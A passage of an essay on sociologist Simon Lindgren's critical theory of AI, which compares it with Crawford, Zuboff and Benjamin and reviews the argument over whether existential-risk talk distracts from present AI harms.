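# Simon Lindgren's place in critical AI studies, and the field's dispute with AI safety

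## Simon Lindgren and the field of critical AI studies

Simon Lindgren is a professor of sociology at Umeå University in Sweden. He is one of the scholars who named and outlined critical AI studies, which treats artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of power, labour, ideology and inequality, and not only as a technology that needs improving. He directs DIGSUM, a research centre at Umeå for the social study of digital technology, and is editor-in-chief of the centre's *Journal of Digital Social Research*. Much of his other work concerns political movements, opinion and identity online. He lists computational text analysis, network analysis and critical approaches to discourse among his methods on Umeå University's *Simon Lindgren* page, so he uses machine learning in his own research as well as criticising AI.

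His critique is part of a wider dispute between critical scholars, who study the harm that AI does today through firms, states and workplaces, and researchers who fear what much more capable systems might do. The names for the two groups overlap, which causes confusion.

### Critical theory, AI ethics and AI safety

Critical theory is social analysis that studies domination in order to help people overcome it. The Frankfurt School, a circle of German philosophers and sociologists around Max Horkheimer, began it in the 1930s. Rudolph (2024), in *Book review of Handbook of critical studies of artificial intelligence*, sums up Horkheimer's idea as a radical analysis of present social and economic conditions, meant to give research a liberating influence. "Critical" here therefore means taking a side as well as being sceptical.

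Critical AI studies applies this attitude to AI, usually alongside feminist, anti-racist and decolonial scholarship. In *Eyeing up the master's tools*, Nyrup (2024) describes the field as research meant to uncover harms and injustices from AI, such as when algorithms amplify racial and gender bias or help someone exploit vulnerable people.

AI ethics studies bias, fairness, privacy, transparency and responsibility in AI systems now in use. Its border with critical AI studies is blurry, but an example shows the difference. Suppose a program that ranks job applicants marks women down. A researcher in AI ethics typically measures the gap, traces it to the training data and proposes a correction. A critical scholar also wants to know why the employer automated the decision, who profits from selling the program, and what an applicant can do about a ranking she never sees.

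AI safety is work on preventing severe harm from AI, above all from systems capable enough to escape human control. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. Its researchers often speak of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many critical scholars distrust talk of existential risk, though Lindgren's first programmatic article on AI does not attack it.

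### From a research agenda to a critical theory

That article dates from 2020. Lindgren and Holmström, in *A Social Science Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, introduced a special issue of Lindgren's journal and complained that the people who study AI are mostly the people who build it. Research then tends to ask whether a system does its job efficiently or responsibly, and seldom what the system is doing in society in the first place. They open with a famous story about Robert Moses, the planner whose low overpasses supposedly kept buses, and so poor and Black New Yorkers, off the parkways. (One of the works they cite for it, by Woolgar and Cooper, has "urban legends" in its title. The example is shakier than they let on.)

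The first of the agenda's four building blocks is to study humans and machines in context. Engineers put intentions and values into an AI system, and people then talk to it and adapt to it. Lindgren and Holmström want one theory that covers both how people talk to each other and how people and machines talk.

The second block treats AI agents as social actors. It draws on actor-network theory, an approach associated with the sociologist Bruno Latour that gives human and non-human participants equal standing in the analysis. The theory's useful notion is delegation, in which an engineer hands a machine a task along with duties and values that a person used to carry. The machine then changes what people do, sometimes in ways nobody planned.

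The third block is that AI is a social construction. Groups form shared assumptions, hopes and fears about a technology, which influence how people use it and therefore what effects it has. The fourth block is datafication, the conversion of social life into data. Datafication also changes researchers' own work, since large datasets can displace slower ways of finding out what people think. Lindgren and Holmström recommend combining computation with interpretation.

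Their tone is friendly. They say they are thrilled that AI researchers have taken up social questions, surprised that those researchers ignore decades of social science on technology, and worried that social scientists have been slow. They list Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a founding text for people who worry about existential risk, among the works that have begun to address the quandaries of AI. They also cite an article called *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* to support the view that developers can learn from social scientists. But they write that social research on AI must move "far past issues of mere usability, fairness, and responsibility".

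Lindgren (2023) edited the *Handbook of Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence*, which has 76 chapters by 127 authors and runs to 940 pages. Its seven parts cover conceptual discussions, AI imaginaries (the pictures of the future that people attach to AI), political economy, ethics and regulation, bias, activism, and the use of AI in particular areas of society. In his introduction, Lindgren argues that existing research is not critical enough. As Rudolph quotes him, "we need to push analyses of AI much further into critical territory". Lindgren also calls AI an "empty signifier" there, which roughly means a term that rival groups can define to suit themselves.

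The contributors do not all want the same thing. Abeba Birhane and Zeerak Talat, who are far from rejecting the technology, describe a project that they regard as decolonial AI. Some 2,500 speakers of te reo Māori recorded 310 hours of speech in ten days, and the project built a speech recogniser with 86% accuracy to help keep the language alive. Kaisla Kajava and Nitin Sawhney advise writers to stop applying "agency" and "autonomy" to AI, because the words hide human responsibility. Their advice is hard to reconcile with the second building block of 2020. None of the chapter titles mentions alignment or existential risk, and the only one containing the word "safe" is about women's rights inside the United Nations.

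Rudolph recommends the Handbook warmly but lists some gaps. It has 123 authors working in Western countries, two in South Africa, and one each in Japan and India, but none from China. Because of its timing, the index has only one entry for ChatGPT, a significant gap for a book about AI published in November 2023.

Other scholars count Lindgren among those who defined the field. McKelvey, Redden and colleagues (2024), in *(Un)Stable Diffusions*, cite his work alongside three others when they name critical AI studies, although their essay appeared in the journal he edits. Offert and Dhaliwal (2025), who are sympathetic to the field, argue in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic* that it has no method of its own. They say critics have carried over the habits of their home disciplines and too often judge a system by a single bad answer from a chatbot. A probabilistic system may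 answer differently the next time, and a later version may not have the fault at all. Critics emphasised that image generators drew hands with too many fingers, but newer models have fixed the problem, which leaves those critiques with little support.

### The complaint about ethics, responsibility and fairness

Lindgren's own theory, *Critical Theory of AI* (Lindgren, 2023), came out at almost the same time as the Handbook. Polity released the book on 17 October 2023, but some libraries catalogue it as Lindgren (2024), after its copyright date. In its description of the book, Polity warns that the social study of AI may shrink to questions of "ethics", "responsibility" and "fairness". Polity calls these issues important but says scholars should approach them through power and contention rather than from an "AI first" perspective.

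Someone who considers "AI first" takes the system's existence for granted and asks how to make it behave better. The job applicant from the earlier example gets a fairer ranking, but it still comes from a machine that her would-be employer chose and another company owns. If Lindgren is right, talking about fairness makes this harder to see, because people try to make the machine fairer before asking whether it should be there. *Critical Theory of AI* develops the point with concepts such as AI as an assemblage, a web of machines, people, firms, laws and ideas. According to a Danish blog review, *Algorithmic capitalism* (2023), the book concludes that demanding ethical AI is not enough.

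According to Rudolph, Lindgren grants in the Handbook's introduction that critical theorists face the challenge of improving AI ethics, not merely criticising it. Waelen (2023), one of the Handbook's contributors, thinks critical theory and AI ethics are already close. In *A critical approach to AI ethics*, she argues that both try to diagnose what is wrong and work out how to overcome it, so that people gain power over their lives. Others are harsher about AI ethics. Mühlhoff (2025), in a manifesto for an ethics of AI that takes power into account, writes that work on bias and fairness backfires by giving the industry a bug-fixing service.

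The complaint seems sound as a warning about which questions to ask first, as the hiring example shows. But the claim that scholars neglect power because they talk about fairness needs evidence, since the same researcher can correct a biased program and also write about who owns AI. Lindgren and two colleagues later collected some evidence that bears on this claim, though their focus was narrower.

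### What 300 articles talk about

In *Tracing Class and Capitalism in Critical AI Research*, published in the journal *tripleC* on 26 April 2024, Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren asked how much room critical AI research gives to class and capitalism. Petter Ericson is a computing scientist at Umeå, and Roel Dobbe, at Delft, studies how accidents and harm arise in complex systems that contain software. The three researchers say they consider the Marxist strain of critical theory crucial and wanted to know how it was faring.

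On 22 June 2023 they searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, for items whose titles, abstracts or keywords paired an AI term ("artificial intelligence", "data science" or "machine learning") with a critical one, such as "social justice", "queer", "decolonial", "critical theory" or any word built on "marx", "feminis", "racis" or "capitalis". The phrase "critical AI studies" was enough by itself. The search returned 1,212 items. Ericson then did most of the sorting, in random order, from the titles, abstracts and keywords. He excluded purely technical papers, papers that used AI only as a tool, and full books. About 380 items remained (elsewhere in the article the figure is 389). The team could get the full text of 309, and nine of those were not in English, which left 300 texts with about 2.6 million words.

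The researchers used distant reading, the literary scholar Franco Moretti's name for looking at patterns across a mass of text, rather than reading every article closely. A program called doc2vec turned each article into a list of 300 numbers, so that articles with similar vocabulary received similar lists. A second procedure sorted the lists into groups. The researchers tried various numbers of groups and settled on six because the resulting map was readable and seemed to explain something. They then looked at the most common words in each group to see what it was about.

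Two groups dealt with gender, one focusing more on bias and the other on feminism and the body. Another two leaned towards law and policy and often discussed bias and fairness. One of these also covered robots and artificial moral agents. The other, which approached fairness in legal terms, appeared to Ericson and colleagues to be the least critical of the six. They quote a Handbook chapter in which Caroline Bassett and Ben Roberts describe "responsible AI" as a technical solution meant to build acceptance for automated decisions. But when Ericson and colleagues looked more closely, they found that many articles in this group mention corporate AI ethics in order to attack it.

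The last two groups concerned capital and labour, and surveillance and power. Together they held 95 articles. The team trained a related program, word2vec, on these alone. It places words close together when they turn up in similar surroundings, and it produced a map full of "commodity", "surplus", "accumulation" and "struggle", which is the standard vocabulary of Marxist political economy. The final step was plain counting. These are some of the average numbers of uses per article:

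| Word or part of a word | In the 95 articles | In the other 205 |
|---|---|---|
| capital | 22.91 | 6.28 |
| class | 1.22 | 0.72 |
| coloni | 8.25 | 2.52 |
| raci | 7.84 | 7.36 |
| gender | 5.60 | 12.69 |
| bias | 3.14 | 14.26 |
| fairness | 1.19 | 6.01 |

The count for "capital" includes "capitalism" and "capitalist", because the researchers also counted most terms when they appeared inside longer words. The contrast in the last two rows is as large as the one in the first. Scholars of capitalism write about bias less than a quarter as often as the rest of the field. Ericson and colleagues suspect that these scholars are averse to the word, which may sound to them like a glitch that someone can adjust rather than a problem in the structure of society.

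They conclude that class analysis is separate from the rest of the field. Articles on capitalism form a distinct subgenre with its own language, while gender, and to a lesser degree race, have spread through the field. They warn that papers adding a critical perspective to ordinary AI research may lose the deeper criticism among other aims, and that papers applying Marx to AI may lack empirical grounding. In a rough extra search of the social sciences and humanities, only 330 of 49,254 items on AI (0.7%) mentioned Marx or capitalism in the title, abstract or keywords. The authors want class analysis to join the mainstream of AI research so that the struggles against capitalism, racism and patriarchy can support one another.

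The broad picture is plausible, but the numbers are weaker evidence than their two decimal places suggest. The authors admit that their search terms helped produce the result. A search for "feminis" and "capitalis" will find papers on feminism and capitalism. The query as printed contains neither "class" nor "labour", so it could easily miss an article on warehouse workers if the abstract never used a word like "capitalism". It also omits "bias" and "fairness", so most ordinary fairness research was never in the sample. The study therefore cannot show how far such research has narrowed the debate about AI as a whole, which is the evidence needed to support Lindgren's complaint.

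The circular reasoning contains a second circularity. The program grouped the articles by their vocabulary, the researchers picked the two groups with the vocabulary of capitalism, and they then found that vocabulary to be more common there. They acknowledge this too, and say that the size of the gaps is the interesting part. But the averages are per article and don't adjust for length, and word counts cannot distinguish a paper that relies on the idea of bias from one that refutes it. Counts of "class" are also ambiguous because in machine learning it is the ordinary term for a category that a program assigns.

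The table's row for "coloni" fits the conclusion badly. The authors name colonialism, along with gender and race, as a theme widely present in the corpus. Yet "coloni" is more than three times as common in the 95 articles as outside them, a higher ratio than for "class" itself. By these figures, the critique of colonialism tends to appear alongside the critique of capitalism, and the contrast with class holds only for gender and race.

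The table and the text also contradict each other on "patriarch". The table gives 0.55 uses per article inside the 95 and 1.24 outside, but the authors report that the word is more frequent inside and offer an explanation. The table is more likely to be right, since every other gender term in it is also more frequent outside.

The exclusion of books is probably the most serious limit. Ericson and colleagues left them out because full texts are hard to get and because an edited volume might be counted twice, as a whole and by chapter. But much of the argument in critical AI studies appears in books. The corpus does not include *Critical Theory of AI* (which appeared four months after the search), Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* or Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology*. Zuboff's book still influenced the outcome. The surveillance group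 had no obvious link to class, but they counted it with the literature on capitalism because of the discussion her book had started.

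## Lindgren's theory beside Crawford, Zuboff and Benjamin

In *Critical Theory of AI*, Lindgren begins with critical theory and then describes AI as an assemblage. The next two chapters are on ideology, one on the ideas behind AI and one on the ideas within it. The rest of the book covers social machines, work and the people AI affects. Earlier books deal with most of these subjects. Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) covers much of what Lindgren includes in the assemblage. Shoshana Zuboff explains the economics in far more detail in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), and Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019) is the obvious book to read alongside the chapter on ideology within AI.

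A real case makes them easier to compare. In 2014 Amazon began building software that scored job applicants from one to five stars, as Reuters reported four years later. Engineers trained it on CVs the company had received over ten years, mostly from men, and the software learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The engineers removed that fault but could not be sure that no others remained. The software also often recommended unqualified people, and with results coming back almost at random, Amazon dropped the project. (The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.)

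### AI as an assemblage

Most people explain what AI is by describing how it works or what it can do. According to *Algorithmic capitalism*, Ove Christensen's review of the book, Lindgren finds both answers too narrow because they treat technology as a separate thing that people decide whether to use. Lindgren also counts the users, owners, laws and beliefs as part of AI.

He builds this idea from two French thinkers. Bruno Latour gives the example of a gunman, a combination of man and gun that can do things neither could do alone. Michel Foucault's *dispositif*, or apparatus, is a mixture of laws, buildings, institutions, knowledge and morality that shapes how people can live. In Amazon's case, Latour would notice that a recruiter with star ratings behaves differently from one with a pile of CVs, because she may never open the CVs rated two stars. Foucault would be more interested in why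 anyone thought merit was a quantity that a company could score.

Crawford examines the same thing through site visits, including to a lithium mine in Nevada and an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. She follows AI from minerals and labour through data and classification to the state. Lindgren borrows from her directly. Rudolph reports that the introduction to Lindgren's Handbook uses Crawford's line that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent" as a starting point. She means that AI is made of natural resources and human work, and that it can't discern anything without enormous amounts of training or rules set by people. Her claim that AI isn't artificial holds up well, but her claim that it isn't intelligent was always weaker, since people need years of training too, and AI systems can do far more now than in 2021.

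In *Considering the Social and Economic Sustainability of AI*, Waelen and van Wynsberghe (2025) draw on both Crawford and Lindgren and detail the material side of the argument. They describe miners who breathe dust and toxins while digging out the lithium, copper and gold that AI hardware needs, and mines that pollute or use up local drinking water. Further along the supply chain, people label images and correct chatbots for online platforms that pay them by the task and do not employ them. Some of these workers, such as women with care duties or migrants still learning the language, value the flexibility, but the work is insecure and reduces their autonomy.

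Does calling all this an assemblage help? Tarleton Gillespie, who studies media and technology, worries that the notion hides the people who clean the data and tune the models. Carrigan (2023), in *How do we visualise an assemblage?*, points out that Lindgren quotes this worry and answers it with Nick Seaver, an anthropologist. Seaver imagines assemblages as huge networked boxes "with hundreds of hands reaching into them". (Carrigan found the image disturbing, and had ChatGPT draw it.)

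Seaver's reply restores people to the analysis but doesn't show whose role matters most. The manager who ordered Amazon's software had more power over it than someone who maintained the servers, but the term "assemblage" covers both equally. Latour's approach makes this problem worse because it deliberately treats all participants alike. Foucault's helps a little because an apparatus serves some strategic purpose, so one can ask whose purpose it serves.

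Crawford's account of the Amazon case is stronger. She says the company had inadvertently built a diagnostic tool, because the software revealed how Amazon had been hiring all along. That explains more than a list of everything connected to the software would. Lindgren's concept is better at including law and belief once the material account is complete, since an account of lithium, for example, doesn't explain why an employer would trust a star rating.

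### Digital capitalism and surveillance capitalism

Christensen quotes Lindgren's phrase "algorithmically driven digital capitalism" and connects it with platform companies that split work into separate tasks for couriers, drivers and programmers. The phrase names a kind of economy but leaves out how the money is made. Lindgren insists that technology is "not an autonomous force". Owners and governments shape it, so it could have turned out differently.

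Zuboff, who taught at Harvard Business School, uses Google as her main example. In its early years, the company recorded what people searched for and clicked on, and used the records to improve its search engine, which benefited users. After the dot-com crash, investors wanted profits. Google found that it had more behavioural data than it needed to improve the service, and that it could use the excess to predict which advertisements a person would click. Zuboff calls this excess behavioural surplus.

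Machine learning turns the surplus into prediction products, which are estimates of what someone will do now, soon or later. Google sells these in what Zuboff calls behavioural futures markets, where the customers are advertisers rather than users. Competition pushes firms to improve their predictions, first by gathering more data and then by gathering new kinds of data from homes, cars and bodies. Eventually they discover that the surest way to predict behaviour is to influence it. Zuboff's best-known case is *Pokémon Go*, a phone game that sent players around real streets in search of imaginary creatures. Businesses paid the game's maker to bring players to their premises.

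Zuboff's account only partly fits Amazon's hiring software. Applicants had sent in their CVs to get jobs, and Amazon reused the CVs to make predictions about other people, which looks very much like behavioural surplus. But Amazon did not sell the predictions or try to change how applicants behaved. It wanted to spend less time reading CVs, an aim that an employer in 1950 would have understood.

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, makes a similar argument in "Capitalism's New Clothes", a long review of Zuboff that *The Baffler* published in 2019. Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism a rogue mutation and contrasts it with firms that depended on the people they served, such as Ford, which paid its workers enough to buy cars. Morozov finds her reasoning circular. In his reading, she says that companies take data because of surveillance capitalism, then treats the fact that they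 take data as proof that surveillance capitalism exists. He thinks ordinary competition for profit already explains the behaviour.

If surveillance capitalism is a deviation from ordinary capitalism, strict data laws could restore a decent version of capitalism. If it is ordinary capitalism using new technology, those laws would not address the cause, and firms would seek profit and control over workers elsewhere.

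Firms that make their money by selling predictions behave somewhat differently from firms that sell goods. Apple makes most of its money from devices and has been able to restrict tracking that Facebook depended on. Zuboff's mechanism explains that difference, which "capitalism" alone does not. Yet Amazon watches its warehouse workers closely without an advertiser paying for it, and a company that sells chatbot subscriptions is mainly selling the work the chatbot does. Zuboff has described one business model accurately, but Morozov is right that it is not the whole system.

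Lindgren's Marxist side puts him closer to Morozov. In an article they wrote together, Lindgren, Ericson and a third colleague call AI "inherently tied to digital capitalism", because both the technology and its data function mainly as commodities. They stress that AI replaces workers and tightens control over those who remain, and they use Amazon's warehouses and the gig economy as examples. They take their criteria for critical analysis from the Marxist media scholar Christian Fuchs, and these include the critique of exploitation and of political economy. Their argument doesn't assume that capitalism was once healthy and has since gone wrong. They still treat Zuboff as an ally. Their broad label, "digital capitalism", covers the hiring software better than hers does, but it predicts much less.

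### Ideology within AI, and the New Jim Code

Lindgren separates the ideology behind AI from the ideology in it. As Waelen and van Wynsberghe explain the distinction, the outlook of the people and companies that make AI shapes the product, and the product then reinforces that outlook among everyone who uses it. They also take from him the idea of reification, which means that people lose sight of where something came from and begin to treat it as given. An applicant who has only ever met automated screening may think of it as simply what applying for a job is like. (Waelen also reviewed the book in *AI & Society* in 2025, according to the University of Bonn's page *Dr Rosalie Waelen* (2025).)

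Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton, had described something similar four years earlier. Her term "New Jim Code" combines computer code with Jim Crow, the laws that segregated Black Americans, and alludes to *The New Jim Crow*, Michelle Alexander's book on mass imprisonment. The term refers to new technologies that reproduce existing inequality while their promoters present them as fairer or more objective than past discrimination, and this reputation for objectivity makes the inequality hard to fight.

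In Benjamin's account, technology can do harm without bad intentions. Some of the designers in her cases openly rank people, while others ignore social divisions. She also discusses cameras that fail to register dark skin while the police use other cameras to watch Black neighbourhoods. Even well-meant fixes can do harm, as with the electronic ankle monitors that officials offer as a humane alternative to jail.

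Early in her book, Benjamin cites an experiment in which researchers sent employers comparable CVs under different names. Applicants with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding ones. If an employer replaces such recruiters with software that learned from their choices, the preference survives, but there is no longer a recruiter to accuse. Amazon's hiring software reproduced a preference for men in this way.

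Benjamin's concept also makes clear what evidence to collect: a gap in results between groups, and a claim by someone that the system is neutral. "Ideology within AI" is wider and vaguer. It can usefully include values, such as efficiency, that disadvantage no particular group, but it is much harder to say what evidence would count against it.

Lindgren goes further than Benjamin when he draws on Katz's *Artificial Whiteness* (2020). Christensen reports that Lindgren uses Katz to argue that AI is a "technology of whiteness" because it mimics and serves the logic of white supremacy. Katz's argument rests partly on the emptiness of the label "AI", whose meaning has shifted over the decades to suit whoever was in power. This is consistent with Lindgren's own description of AI as an empty signifier. But it is odd to say that the technology has a racial content if its label has no fixed meaning.

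Arguing from what is "behind" a system to what is "in" it also needs more care than it usually gets. Waelen and van Wynsberghe say that products from OpenAI and Google reflect the neoliberal, mostly white and male setting they come from. They may be right, but knowing who built a system does not establish what is in it. At Amazon the bias came from ten years of CVs, and a team of women training the same software on those CVs would probably have got much the same result.

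### Two meanings of one word

Christensen likes the book but thinks Lindgren uses "ideology" in two senses without admitting it. The first, which Christensen traces to Foucault, is the set of values that circulate together with knowledge and power. The second is false consciousness, the Marxist idea that a ruling class deceives people about their own situation. This second sense assumes there is a truth for people to be wrong about. Foucault distrusted the word "ideology" for that reason, as he was interested in how societies come to count some statements as true.

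The objection is correct, and it affects what fact-checking can correct in practice. Anyone with access to the software can show that the belief "the star rating is objective" is false. But an applicant who comes to think of herself as a list of skills to optimise, and rewrites her CV accordingly, isn't mistaken, because the software does reward this. The system has changed how she sees herself, and fact-checking can't reverse that.

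Lindgren has a concept for her case, interpellation, which Christensen traces to the French Marxist Louis Althusser. In Althusser's example, a policeman shouts "Hey, you there!" in the street, and the person who turns round has already accepted the role of suspect. Althusser treats ideology as something people live in and act out, so Lindgren could have used his work to connect the two senses of ideology. By Christensen's account, Lindgren leaves them unconnected. A reader can clear up most of the resulting confusion by asking whether each claim is about a false belief or a way of life. The distinction between ideology behind AI and ideology in AI does not separate the two senses, because either sense can apply in either place.

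### Consent or refusal

Lindgren takes his remedy from Jürgen Habermas, the leading figure of the Frankfurt School's second generation. Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects approves, or could approve, of it as a participant in a practical discussion. Lindgren concludes that the "moral architecture" of algorithmic systems must be based on the practical participation of the people those systems affect.

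Christensen also objects that this does not fit the rest of the book. Habermas trusts reasonable conversation to arrive at a common good, while the poststructuralists Lindgren relies on, Foucault above all, doubt that reason can stand outside power. *Critical bioethics* distinguishes Critical Theory, the Frankfurt School, from lower-case critical theory, an umbrella term for many approaches. Lindgren works in the lower-case sense, which is broad enough to include both.

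There is a good reason to combine Foucault and Habermas. Habermas complained that Foucault attacks domination without explaining what is wrong with it. Someone who uses Foucault to expose domination in a hiring system still needs grounds for saying that the system should change, and Habermas offers some. But Foucault's doubts also apply to Habermas's remedy. If the system has taught applicants to see scoring as normal, it may also have produced their approval. Lindgren would need to say when consent counts, and nothing in Christensen's account suggests that he does.

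Ellmers (2021), in *Von der Geschichtsphilosophie zur Formalpragmatik*, argues that Habermas never manages to derive the principle of universalisation on which his ethics depends. The assemblage also makes Habermas's rule harder to apply, because it enlarges the group of people affected. Amazon's applicants and recruiters could perhaps meet in a room, but actual agreement becomes impossible once the group includes the miners, the data workers and everyone near the mine. If the test is instead what they "could" approve, somebody has to guess their answer, most likely the company.

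Dan McQuillan, a lecturer at Goldsmiths in London, agrees with Lindgren that the people affected by AI should decide about it, but Lindgren leaves open that they might accept it. In *Post-Humanism, Mutual Aid* (2021), McQuillan starts from a point that most AI ethicists accept, that machine learning can learn only from past data and so perpetuates existing biases. He draws a much harsher conclusion in *Resisting AI* (2022). As Ericson and colleagues summarise it, he argues that AI has racist, sexist, colonial and capitalist roots, that it is intensifying exploitation now, and that any tactic that slows, hinders or sabotages its use is valid. He also proposes mutual aid and workers' and people's councils.

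McQuillan's position has one clear advantage in the Amazon case, because scrapping the software was the right decision and a procedure for improving it might have led Amazon to keep it. But Amazon did not need a general case against AI to abandon a tool that picked people almost at random. McQuillan's refusal makes a difference only where the software works well enough for an employer to want to keep it.

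Refusal is too sweeping as a general rule. Two of the Handbook's authors praise a Māori speech recogniser that uses machine learning and that speakers of the language built for their own purposes. A method's tainted origin also does not determine what it can do. Lindgren and his colleagues used machine learning to find out how much critical scholars write about capitalism, so he can hardly think the whole technique is unusable.

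*Black feminism and Artificial Intelligence* takes a position in between. It addresses the problem that critics mostly work inside the institutions they criticise, and recommends a continuum of action, from structural critique that aims to transform AI to small strategic improvements. A review of *Atlas of AI* in boundary 2 online doubted that the public would join a campaign against AI, calling opposition to an obscure branch of computer science "a rhetorical non-starter". That was fair when few people had knowingly used AI, but it is much less convincing now that AI is widely discussed.

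### A new theory or a synthesis?

Lindgren's admirers describe his book as a synthesis. In her endorsement, Benjamin calls it "a powerfully curated discussion" that combines established and newer scholarship. Frank Pasquale, a law professor who writes on algorithms, says it "surveys and re-contextualizes" critical work on AI. Neither credits him with a new theory, rightly, because he takes the idea of the assemblage from Latour and Foucault, the political economy from Marxists, and the remedy from Habermas. The most useful tool of his own is the distinction between ideology behind AI and ideology in it, though claims about each need separate evidence.

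Herbert Marcuse and others in the early Frankfurt School wrote about technology at length, but their successors largely dropped the subject. In the announcement of her April 2025 talk, SydPhil's *WIP presentation Rosalie Waelen 22 April* (2025), Waelen quotes Gerard Delanty and Neal Harris, who found technology "curiously absent" from contemporary critical theory. Lindgren's synthesis was worth making because it made the subject accessible again to students who would not have turned to Marcuse to understand a chatbot.

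David Berry's *Synthetic media and computational capitalism* (2025) attempts new theory. Berry thinks generative AI has changed the conditions for criticising ideology, because it produces works that have no original. He calls this change the Inversion, in which people may come to treat AI-generated things as more real than human ones, and he proposes an "inversional critique" that would work on the technical, cultural and infrastructural levels at once. He also separates the ideological content of what AI generates from the ideological effect of generating it by algorithm. His theory is bolder than anything in Lindgren, but it is also narrower. It would not have helped to analyse Amazon's software, which gave people stars and generated nothing that could be mistaken for a human author's work.

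## Does concern about AI catastrophe distract from present harms?

Crawford, Zuboff and Benjamin write about harms that are happening now, such as biased hiring, surveillance and badly paid data work. Many scholars who study these harms believe that talk of human extinction makes them harder to fix, because it takes up limited attention, money and lawmakers' time. The people who made this distraction argument prominent in 2023 were mostly computer scientists and linguists, and Lindgren was not among them.

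### The case for distraction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, objected within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Timnit Gebru founded. They wrote that "it is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They called the harms of AI "real and present", blamed the people and companies that deploy it, and wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the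 paper, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

Four researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, published a fuller version of the argument that summer. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, defends all three premises the argument needs: the supply of attention and money is more or less fixed, talk of extinction moves some of it away from present harms, and extinction is too unlikely to justify the move.

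They point out that governments pass only so many laws a year and that academics can't study every risk. They compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which could happen but on which society spends little because climate change is more pressing. They also say that one goal can get in the way of another. For example, limits on the open release of AI models might help keep a dangerous system under control, but could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

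The distraction argument depends mostly on extinction being improbable, because if the danger is serious, it is sensible to move attention towards it. Richards and colleagues also claim that putting existential risk first may hurt work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". That doesn't follow from finite attention, since an hour spent on hiring software is also an hour not spent on extinction. It follows only if extinction is so unlikely that neglecting it does no harm, or if work on present harms also takes care of the distant ones. They believe something close to both. They also admit that talk of rogue AI draws policymakers' attention to AI safety, which suggests that total attention can grow.

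### Can one worry feed another?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who says his heart is on the safety side, mainly replies that the two concerns may not compete for attention. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he asks the reader to imagine two neighbouring fields that share a pool of attention. If the pool is fixed, one field can grow only at the other's expense. But growth in one may also persuade people that the whole subject matters, and some of the new attention may reach the other.

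Suppose newspapers run 100 articles a year on the dangers of AI, 60 about present harms and 40 about extinction. If extinction stories rise to 80 and the total stays at 100, stories about present harms drop to 20. If the total instead rises to 160 because editors become more interested in AI, stories about present harms rise to 80. Häggström says that which of these happens is an empirical question. He doesn't claim to know the answer, and says critics have been too certain of it.

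Häggström had planned to describe two camps that accuse each other of taking all the attention, but he found that calls for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. From the safety side he found little more than an occasional snide remark and a comparison by Geoffrey Hinton, who ranked AI takeover as the more serious threat but added that people need to confront bias urgently. Häggström bases this on his reading and conversations, not on a count. Researchers who are happy with their share of attention also have little reason to complain, so the pattern would look much the same if the critics were right that AI safety distracts from present harms.

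Some people who work on present harms also want future risks addressed. In VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, Alondra Nelson, who had recently left the Biden administration, cited her working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both need urgent attention.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assess the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Critics say such talk brings hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future too. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it takes attention from present harms.

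Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm about AI. Companies also care about present embarrassments. Google, for example, took Gemini's image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", though they accept some trade-offs. Cleaning bias out of training data, for example, may do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

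Their logic is good, but their evidence consists mostly of American anecdotes, and Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. They could also have drawn more from the Newsom case. Besides worrying about the burden on companies, Newsom objected that the bill concentrated on the largest models and overlooked smaller ones that might do as much damage. So an appeal to other risks helped to defeat a law against catastrophe, although Richards and colleagues denied that concern about present harms distracts from catastrophic ones.

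### What extinction stories do to readers

Two studies from 2023 tried to measure whether concern about AI catastrophe distracts from present harms. Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself nearer the safety camp, looked at what happened after the risk of extinction from AI became news that spring. Häggström reports that attention and resources for AI ethics seem to have grown during the rest of the year, although too much else was happening to identify the cause. Friedrich (2023), in *More evidence X-risk amplifies action against current AI*, surveyed 82 people. Those who answered questions about AI safety first were more willing to support policy against AI bias, and no measure of concern about bias fell. With so few people, though, the survey could easily have missed a modest distraction effect.

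In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report a much larger test, consisting of three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines with short lead texts on either AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

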